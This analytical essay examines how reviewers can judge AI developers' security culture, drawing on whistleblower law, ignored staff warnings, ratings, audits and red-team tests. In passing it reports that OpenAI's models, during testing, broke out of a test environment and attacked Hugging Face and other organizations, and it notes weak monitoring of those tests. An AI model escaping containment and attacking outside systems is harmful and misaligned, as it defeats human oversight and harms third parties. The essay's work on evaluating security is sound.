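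Protection under SB 53 depends on the subject of the report as well as the job of the person making it. The act protects a covered employee who reasonably believes that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act's own rules. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in damage, from a single incident, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon.

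Suppose an engineer at the invented developer Alder finds the unofficial copy of a model on a poorly protected cluster and reports it. To use the first ground, the engineer would need good reason to believe that the copy created a specific danger on that scale. The second ground may be easier to use. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights. If Alder has promised in its framework to keep all weights on approved clusters, the copy may violate the act. If it has promised only "appropriate safeguards", the engineer has a much weaker case, so a developer that makes vaguer promises gives its staff less protection.

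The engineer may not be a covered employee under SB 53 if their job is to keep the cluster running. An older California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of a law or regulation, so it could apply if the copy breaches SB 53. A complaint that the sales department's software has weak passwords would often fall outside both laws, even though Cathedral got into Anthropic through ordinary business software.

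European law gives a more direct route. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the equipment it runs on. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. An engineer could therefore report that weights are badly protected without showing that a catastrophe might follow. Under the directive, a company must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. If the company later penalizes the person who reported, it must prove that it had another reason. Such a rule would have put the burden of proof on OpenAI in its dispute with Aschenbrenner, but an engineer employed in San Francisco probably could not rely on it.

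The US Congress has considered closing the gap explicitly. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced in May 2025, covered reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology.

Because SB 53 requires large Californian developers to have a speak-up channel, having one no longer does much to distinguish them. The required updates and summaries could be more useful, since a reviewer could use them to measure how quickly a company responds and see what it changes, but outsiders will seldom see them. According to the bill summary on CalMatters, even the reports that covered employees make to the state are exempt from California's public-records law. The exemption protects those employees but also keeps the public from seeing any pattern in their reports.

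### What OpenAI's staff say they warned about

Outsiders learn about ignored warnings at AI developers mostly from journalists. In emails seen by the New York Times, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to DT Next's version of the story. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face and other organizations.

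Times reporters viewed the messages, so the warning and the reply are fairly well established, although the reporters may not have seen the whole exchange. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards rests on what the employees said. Two employees also said that staff had raised concerns about testing for months and had asked about flaws in the software that manages day-to-day safety. They said managers dismissed these questions or acted on them too slowly. Acting too slowly is a lesser failure than ignoring a warning, and it is unclear from the story how often each happened.

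Closer monitoring might have let staff stop the attack sooner, but it would not by itself have kept the models inside the test environment. The warning was therefore about a related weakness and did not predict the attack.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes all security concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting safety issues and recognizes "a need to move faster". The story does not quote him disputing the emails. Having such channels does not answer the criticism, because the two employees had already reached top executives.

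The Reuters investigation carried by NDTV covers a longer period, beginning before ChatGPT's launch. Its five sources said employees took their concerns to top leaders and the board, and argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology with relative ease. Reuters also quotes Will DePue, a former researcher who resigned in April 2026 and wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". He was referring to the industry's leaders in general and did not describe a particular warning.

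OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organizations in the world and invests heavily in security, but this does not explain what happened to the complaints. It also says it now regularly reviews its internal tools, which is more relevant because the reviews would be a change in one of the areas the sources criticized.

According to three people in the Reuters story, the tools that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed included its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which researchers test new models. This closely fits what happened in July, but Reuters published the story afterwards and does not report that the three had raised the problem at the time, so the story does not show that anyone warned OpenAI beforehand.

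The two employees who spoke to the Times may be among the five who spoke to Reuters, so the two stories rest on five to seven people. All of them chose to speak to journalists, which satisfied colleagues had less reason to do. Still, the stories agree on how managers responded, and the emails, which predate the attack, support part of the Times account.

### The resignation from Anthropic

A developer's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is much weaker evidence about security than some reports suggest. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин*, which relays a Washington Post story on Cathedral's intrusion, cites the resignation as an example of staff concern about careless security. It reports that he left because Anthropic was taking unjustified risks by discussing critical work on ordinary messaging tools such as Slack. Infobae names him as Jacob Coxon and suggests that Cathedral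 proved him right.

In his original posts, which The Tribune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reprints at length, Coxon instead accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to build AI that can improve itself and becomes far more capable than people. He called entering the last stage of this race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company’s Slack". In context, he is objecting to a private company making such a decision for everyone else. The posts do not discuss whether Slack is secure or how well Anthropic protects its weights.

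His later interviews support this reading. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, although he feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he also rejects the label of whistleblower, because he believes he said in public what AI researchers already discuss in private. None of these accounts describes him giving Anthropic a security warning that managers ignored.

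Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first equity would have vested. Giving up that equity makes his sincerity more credible, but a sincere fear of human extinction is not evidence about access controls. It is also hard to tell from this case how Anthropic treats critics, because Coxon had already left when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with him more than he disagreed. Two current employees also publicly agreed with Coxon, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026). How Anthropic treats them over the next year will be more informative, because it still controls their pay and promotion.

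### Three warnings at other companies

Specific security warnings at older technology companies can be compared more closely with later events, and the closest match is at Microsoft. ProPublica's *Microsoft Chose Profit Over Security and Left U.S. Government Vulnerable to Russian Hack, Whistleblower Says* (2024) describes a weakness that Andrew Harris, a Microsoft security specialist, found in 2016. It involved a program that let staff at many organizations log in once to use their cloud services. An intruder who controlled the server running that program could forge logins and read cloud data while appearing to be a legitimate user.

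Harris says he pressed colleagues for years to address the problem. Microsoft's security response centre reasoned that an attacker would already need control of the customer's server, so the weakness did not cross a "security boundary". Product managers also resisted his temporary fix, which would have made users log in more than once. According to Harris, they feared alarming the federal government while Microsoft was competing for its cloud business. He left in August 2020. A few months later, investigators discovered that Russian hackers had entered many organizations through updates to software from another company, SolarWinds, and used the weakness Harris described to reach some victims' cloud data.

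Microsoft told ProPublica that protecting customers is always its highest priority, that its response team takes every security issue seriously, and that its assessment of this issue had been reviewed several times and matched the industry consensus. The company's technical argument has some merit, since the hackers did need to get into the victims' networks first, but defences inside a network exist to limit what an intruder can do once inside.

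Other evidence supports criticism of Microsoft's security culture. In April 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, reported on a different intrusion, in which hackers linked to China read senior officials' email. The board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. It did not rely on Harris's account, and it had interviewed the company.

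Peiter Zatko's warnings about Twitter are harder to compare with later events because they were so broad. Twitter hired Zatko, a well-known hacker, as head of security in 2020 after intruders had taken over celebrities' accounts, and dismissed him in January 2022. In a complaint to US authorities that became public that August, he alleged that about half the staff had access to sensitive systems, that many servers ran outdated software and that foreign governments had placed agents in the company. Twitter said it had dismissed him for ineffective leadership and poor performance, and called his account a false narrative.

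That same month, a jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent for Saudi Arabia in 2014 and 2015. The conviction supports Zatko's claim that such infiltration was possible, but it does not confirm a prediction, because the conduct predated his complaint. Later events at Twitter are also a poor test of his claims, because Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed much of its staff. The Wall Street Journal reported that Twitter had agreed to pay Zatko about $7m before his complaint became public. The settlement concerned his lost pay, so it does not show whether his security claims were correct.

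In the most recent case, Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued its owner, Meta, in September 2025. He alleges that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data and could copy it without detection, and that managers retaliated after he raised this with senior executives. Meta says it dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims distort its work. It also says the federal agency that handles such retaliation complaints had already dismissed his. Unlike in Harris's case, no known theft matches the warning, so a reviewer must judge it from access records and the company's response at the time.

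Both Zatko and Baig led security at the companies they criticized, so they had much more standing than an ordinary engineer. Both companies said they dismissed them for poor performance. That may be true in either case, but it is an easy claim for an employer to make, and outsiders can hardly ever check it.

### Why memorable warnings look so accurate

People remember the Harris case because the attack happened. Ignored warnings rarely become news unless an incident follows, which makes them look more accurate than they are. Suppose that managers at large technology companies ignore 400 serious security warnings in a year, and that 20 of these (5%) come before a related incident. Journalists hear about ten of those 20, because after an incident they look for people who saw it coming, but they hear about only four of the other 380. Someone who follows the news would know of 14 ignored warnings,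 ten of which (71%) seemed to come true.

Large companies also receive warnings about many weaknesses. If a company has 100 weaknesses and staff have complained about 60 of them, an intruder who exploits one at random has a 60% chance of choosing one of those 60. Reporters could then truthfully write that the company ignored a warning, even though the complaints had no predictive value. The complaints would be predictive only if intruders were more likely to exploit a weakness when staff had complained about it. Harris described a precise technique that attackers later used, which makes coincidence less likely. But nobody outside Microsoft knows how many other techniques its engineers warned about that no attacker used.

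Some of the bias runs the other way. A warning that managers act on may prevent an incident, leaving nothing to report. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which followed concerns from its own researchers, is an unusual case that became public. A warning of theft can also be right without anyone knowing, if the theft goes unnoticed.

A reviewer should therefore judge a developer's response to a warning by what its managers knew at the time, whether or not an incident followed. If Microsoft's reason for leaving the flaw alone in 2017 was weak, it would have been just as weak if the Russian hackers had never used the flaw. A manager who asked a competent person to check a warning, compared the risk with the cost of a repair and wrote down a sensible reason for waiting may have been right even if an attack followed.

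A reviewer with access to a developer's records could avoid selecting cases by their outcome by asking for every security concern that staff raised in one three-month period a year or two earlier. For each concern, the reviewer would ask who made the decision, how long it took, what changed and whether the person who raised it still works there. The reviewer should choose the period, because the company could otherwise avoid the months before an incident. Interviews would still be necessary, since the records cannot include concerns that employees decided not to raise.

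## Combining the signs, and what only direct testing shows

A reviewer who has sampled how a developer handled its staff's concerns still has to weigh the result alongside the size of the security team, the bounty terms and everything else on file. If the signs are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose a developer shows three good signs, each with a ratio of 2, and the reviewer starts from a 30% probability of adequate security, or odds of 3/7:

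3/7 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24/7, a probability of about 77%

Now suppose that wealth produces all three signs, so that a developer with one always has the other two. The second and third signs then add no information, so the odds double only once, to 6/7, and the probability is 46%. The same three signs can therefore mean that a developer is probably secure or that it is more likely than not insecure.

The calculation requires signs to be independent only among developers that are equally secure. Signs of good security tend to appear together because well-secured developers show more of them, and this does not distort the calculation. But if, among badly secured developers, those with large security teams also tend to offer generous bounties, a reviewer who has already counted the team learns much less from the bounty.

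Most real cases probably fall between the two extremes. Suppose 80% of adequately secure developers and 40% of the others show the first sign. Among developers that show the first sign, 90% of the adequately secure ones and 75% of the others also show the second. Among those that show both, 95% of the adequately secure ones and 90% of the others show the third. The three ratios are now 2, 1.2 and about 1.06, and together they raise the probability to only 52%.

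When signs overlap like this, a missing sign is more informative than an additional one. If the developer shows the first sign but lacks the second, the ratio is 10/25, or 0.4, and the probability falls from 46% to about 26%. For each new sign, a reviewer should ask how often a badly secured developer with the earlier signs would also show the new one.

If the reviewer already knew that the developer was rich, signs that only reflect wealth add nothing at all.

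### Signs that share a cause

Nobody has measured these overlaps at AI developers, so the table gives judgements based on how each sign comes about.

| Pair of signs | What could produce both | Likely overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Large security team; high bounty payments | Wealth | Large |
| Published safety framework; anonymous reporting channel | SB 53, which requires both | Nearly complete among large Californian developers |
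| Engineers moved to security; a pause in training | One public incident, as at OpenAI in 2026 | Large |
| Board risk committee; long public account of cyber threats | A stock market listing | Moderate |
| Press reports of ignored warnings; press reports of retaliation | The same unhappy employees talking to reporters | Moderate to large |
| Fast repairs after bounty reports; fast repairs after staff reports | Somebody with the authority to order repairs | Large |
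| Prompt patching; fair treatment of critics | Good management in general | Small |

The two kinds of fast repair differ from the other pairs because the authority that causes both is itself part of good security. A reviewer who finds both kinds has good evidence of that authority, but has mostly measured the same thing twice.

Published ratings suggest how large such overlaps may be. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six areas. Converting the letter grades to numbers on the usual American scale gives a correlation of about 0.95 between governance and information sharing. Well-run companies may do better at both, but a company that publishes little will also get poor marks in both, and a grader impressed by a company in one area may grade it more generously in another. A reader who treats the six grades as six separate findings is probably counting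 some of the evidence several times.

### The verdict on Microsoft

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is a rare official judgement of a technology company's security culture. Hackers linked to China obtained a cryptographic key that Microsoft had created in 2016, and they used it to forge proof that they were legitimate users. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

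The Board had far more access than most reviewers of AI developers can expect. Microsoft cooperated fully, gave briefings and answered questions in writing. The Board also gathered information from 20 organizations and experts, and it asked Google, Amazon and Oracle how they protected similar systems.

Several of its findings concern decisions that put something else ahead of security. Microsoft replaced the signing keys for its consumer accounts by hand until 2021, when it stopped entirely after a major cloud outage linked to this process. It had not finished an automatic system and had no alert for keys that were too old. The 2016 key, due for retirement in March 2021, therefore still worked in 2023, and a separate flaw let this consumer key open corporate mailboxes. Suspending the manual process after the outage may have been sensible, but leaving it suspended for two years without a replacement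 is much harder to defend.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, through an alert that the department's own staff had built. The alert used detailed logs that came only with a more expensive licence.

The strongest evidence about culture is what Microsoft did after the theft. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, that the key had ended up in a copy of a crashed program's memory. It soon realized that it had found no such copy containing the key, and told the Board in November. But it corrected the public statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft had argued that the errors were "not material", but customers who believed the explanation would have thought that Microsoft knew how the hackers got in. A correction would have embarrassed the company somewhat but done it little other harm.

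The Cyber Safety Review Board listed seven grounds for calling Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It accepted that any one of the failings might be understandable but argued that together they revealed a failure of culture. But the grounds are not all independent, because the suspended replacement of keys, the missing alert and the failure to notice the theft all involve one neglected system. Another ground, that many people depend on Microsoft's products, is a reason to hold the company to a high standard but doesn't show whether it met that standard.

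The comparison with other cloud companies adds further evidence. After a 2009 hacking campaign showed that attackers were interested in these systems, Google and others rebuilt theirs, which suggests that the work was feasible and that competitors thought it worth doing. The slow correction also adds evidence, because decisions about public statements have little to do with key management.

### What Microsoft changed, and the advantage of hindsight

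By early July 2023, Microsoft had revoked the stolen key, fixed the flaw that let it open corporate mail, and replaced its other signing keys with new ones from a system it considered safer. In November it announced the Secure Future Initiative, and it also changed its security leadership. The Board wanted the chief executive and directors to oversee the reforms personally and publish a plan with dates. It also suggested that Microsoft delay new features until security had improved substantially, which is close to what Anthropic did voluntarily in 2026. In May 2024, Microsoft announced that part of its top executives' pay would depend on progress in security. This gives executives a reason to care about security, but a reviewer would learn more by checking whether the consumer keys now change automatically.

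The Board also cited a separate intrusion by Russian hackers, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, as a sign that the company had not yet fixed its weaknesses. Microsoft had not fixed them, but the programme it had announced two months before the disclosure had hardly had time to work.

A reviewer in 2022 would have found it much harder to reach the same verdict. Suppose a company has 500 postponed security jobs and a reviewer has time to study 25. The chance that those 25 include the one a thief will later exploit is 5%. After a breach, investigators can start with that job and work backwards. They usually get better cooperation, because a company under public pressure has less freedom to refuse. They also know the outcome, which makes earlier decisions look more foolish than they did at the time. Even with these advantages, Microsoft examined 46 possible explanations and could not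 establish how the hackers had obtained the key.

However, if 15 of the 25 jobs had been waiting for years and nobody had written down why, the earlier reviewer would have evidence of a poor security culture without knowing which weakness a thief would eventually use.

### Ratings from public documents

Ratings of AI developers rely mainly on what the companies publish. For the 2026 index, a panel of seven experts graded companies on 37 indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the best overall grades were a C+ for Anthropic and a C each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The index covers evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and outsiders broke into OpenAI and Anthropic.

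These grades are a poor guide to how well companies protect model weights from theft. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot assess what companies spend on this protection because they rarely disclose it. It also acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure, and it has to assume that official company reports are truthful.

Some of its findings do bear on these signs. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. The institute also scores each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on each of 29 criteria. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all get full marks for protecting people who report poor risk management or cybersecurity. All nine companies get zero for checking, for a year after an investigation,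 that nobody has punished the person who reported. All nine also get zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work.

A zero is hard to interpret because the institute gives one whenever it finds no information. The institute fills some gaps with a voluntary survey. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part for the first time. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026, but xAI, which had answered in 2025, did not.

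Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed only the text of twelve companies' published policies on severe risks. They scored each policy on 65 criteria, giving 0% where it did not mention a practice and 100% where it described the practice to the highest standard. They scored firm promises higher than phrases such as "may consider". Risk culture is one of six parts of their governance score, alongside decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency. A company therefore gets marks for culture by describing it in its policy.

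| | Governance promises (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 (Future of Life Institute, 2026) | Overall governance grade (Future of Life Institute, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 5.7 | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | 5.4 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 5.6 | C− |
| Meta | 15% | 4.7 | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 1.0 | F |

The two assessments disagree most strikingly about xAI, which scores slightly above Google DeepMind for governance promises but gets an F from the institute's panel. Some of the difference may come from policy changes between the assessments. But Stelling and colleagues warn that a company with good practices and sparse documents can score below one with better documents and weaker practices. They mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying safety document, although it had promised to share its test results.

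The researchers also disclose that their organization, SaferAI, helped write the policy of G42, an AI company that came third overall and second for governance. The criteria come from an earlier paper that shares several authors with the assessment, so a company that takes the raters' advice will naturally score well. This doesn't make the scores wrong, and the researchers published their reasons and supporting quotations for every score so that readers can check them.

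This assessment measures only promises, while the index also considers conduct. The panel reviewed each company's whistleblowing policy and how the company had treated people who spoke up. It found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. The gap was widest at Meta, which has enforced a non-disparagement agreement. That gap helps explain why Meta's governance grade is lower than its policy score suggests. Panel members chose their own weights, so nobody can calculate how much of any grade comes from conduct.

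Measures of conduct can also mislead. The institute counts few public leaks as part of a good record because it takes them as a sign that the company deals with problems internally, but frightened employees don't leak much either. It also suggests a stronger measure, an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

Written promises still have some legal force under SB 53, but they help a reviewer most when someone can check whether the company kept them. Checking requires more access than the people who produce public ratings have.

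### What more access buys

Public facts can support the claim that a company has made a promise or adopted a visible practice, but a company can improve its score on this evidence just by writing better. Confidential documents, such as minutes, repair records and lists of exceptions, can show how the company dealt with particular problems. The company can still pick flattering examples or write new documents for the reviewer. To make this harder, the reviewer should choose the cases and ask for original files with their editing history.

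Documents do not show whether people read the requests they approve. Interviews and anonymous surveys can support claims about ordinary habits, especially if the questions are about what colleagues do. If an interviewer at Alder asked how an engineer would get a file approved quickly on a Friday afternoon, several people would probably mention the friendly colleague. Managers can game interviews by choosing who speaks, briefing those people beforehand or sending a lawyer to sit in. They can spoil a survey by hinting that bad results would lower the value of everyone's shares. Anonymity also fails if the company breaks down the results by team and a team has only four members. The reviewer should therefore choose participants at random and keep individual answers away from managers.

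Internal auditors can follow a company's work throughout the year, check how it manages its risks, and report directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) distinguishes three things that internal auditors could examine at an AI developer: the models, the systems around them, and the way the company makes decisions. Testing a model's behaviour does not stop someone from copying its weights, so a reviewer concerned with theft needs audits of access, monitoring, incident response, and who can override a refusal.

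An audit can support the claim that a control worked over a period. Suppose auditors randomly pick 60 requests to export weights and find that two administrators approved each one. If 5% of all requests had lacked two approvals, a sample of 60 would include none of them only about 5% of the time, so the true share is probably smaller. But the sample can't show whether the second administrator read each request, or whether anyone copied weights without making a request.

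A company can game an audit by leaving awkward areas out of the annual plan or by appointing a chief auditor who depends on the founders' goodwill. Audits also go out of date. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover about three releases. They found little evidence that outside checks of AI developers cover company-wide governance yet. Internal audit may be uncommon too, since Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve policies they scored a zero for it.

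More access also creates a security risk, because an auditor who can read logs and source code is one more person a spy could bribe or impersonate. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access, having them work in a closed room that no data can leave, and ending their access after a set time. An in-house auditor exposes fewer secrets to outsiders but is less independent of the company.

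### Inspection and simulated theft

Inspectors can test a control directly, for example by requesting an export with only one approval or trying the login of someone who left last week. These tests can support the claim that a specific control works now on the systems they inspected. The simplest way for a company to game an inspection is to show a well-secured cluster and leave out a poorly secured one. At Alder, an inspector who visited only the approved cluster would find encryption, logging and double approvals working properly but miss the unofficial copy. Inspectors should therefore run their own search for copies of the weights instead of relying on the company's list.

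A red-team exercise is a penetration test with a chosen target, such as the weights. The hired team can combine a stolen password, a careless approval and an unmonitored server, each of which might look minor to an inspector. The exercise can support a claim about a specified attacker, for instance that five skilled people starting with an ordinary employee's login could not copy the weights in six weeks. It can also show whether the company's staff noticed the team.

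How much a failed attack proves depends on the attacking team's skill. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team would reach the weights at 60% of inadequately secure developers and 10% of adequately secure ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 90/40, or 2.25, and the probability of adequate security rises from 30% to 49%. This failure is hardly stronger evidence than one ordinary good sign. If a better team would succeed at 90% of inadequately secure developers and 10% of the others, its failure has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability from 30% to 79%. A success by either team would lower it to 7% or less. Testing firms know how often they reach their targets at other companies, so reviewers have a firmer basis for estimating these figures than they do for most signs of culture.

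A company can game a red-team exercise by hiring a weak team, warning its staff, forbidding the most promising attack routes, or repeating the test until it passes and reporting only the last result. The reviewer should choose the team and see every report. Even with an honest company, the exercise has limits, because a red team will not threaten an employee's family or spend three years building a career inside the company, and an intelligence service might do both.

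### Does anyone still need indicators of culture?

A reviewer could reasonably ask why they should examine reporting lines and whistleblower policies when a hired team can try to steal the weights. A good red team already exploits bad habits. At Alder, it would find the friendly colleague, so the test result would already reflect how the firm's culture strengthens or weakens its defences that day. The signs are also easy to imitate, and the Microsoft case suggests that a confident judgment about culture may be possible only after the damage is done. On this view, a reviewer with a limited budget should spend all of it on tests.

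A test covers the systems as they were on one day, while culture affects what happens afterwards. Suppose two developers pass the same test, and at each of them a serious weakness appears, on average, 20 months after staff closed the last one. Staff at the first developer take one month to find and fix it, while staff at the second take ten. Over the long run, the first developer is exposed for one month in 21, or about 5% of the time, and the second for ten months in 30, or a third of the time, a difference the test could not detect.

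Frequent tests would reveal most slow repairs, so job titles, committees and published policies add little once good tests are available. A record of how the company responded to earlier findings remains useful because it is direct evidence of what people do when security requires them to give something up. More tests also cannot show whether executives will delay next year's launch because of an unfixed flaw. A reviewer who can run only one full exercise could at least return unannounced six months later and check whether the company has closed the routes that the red team used.
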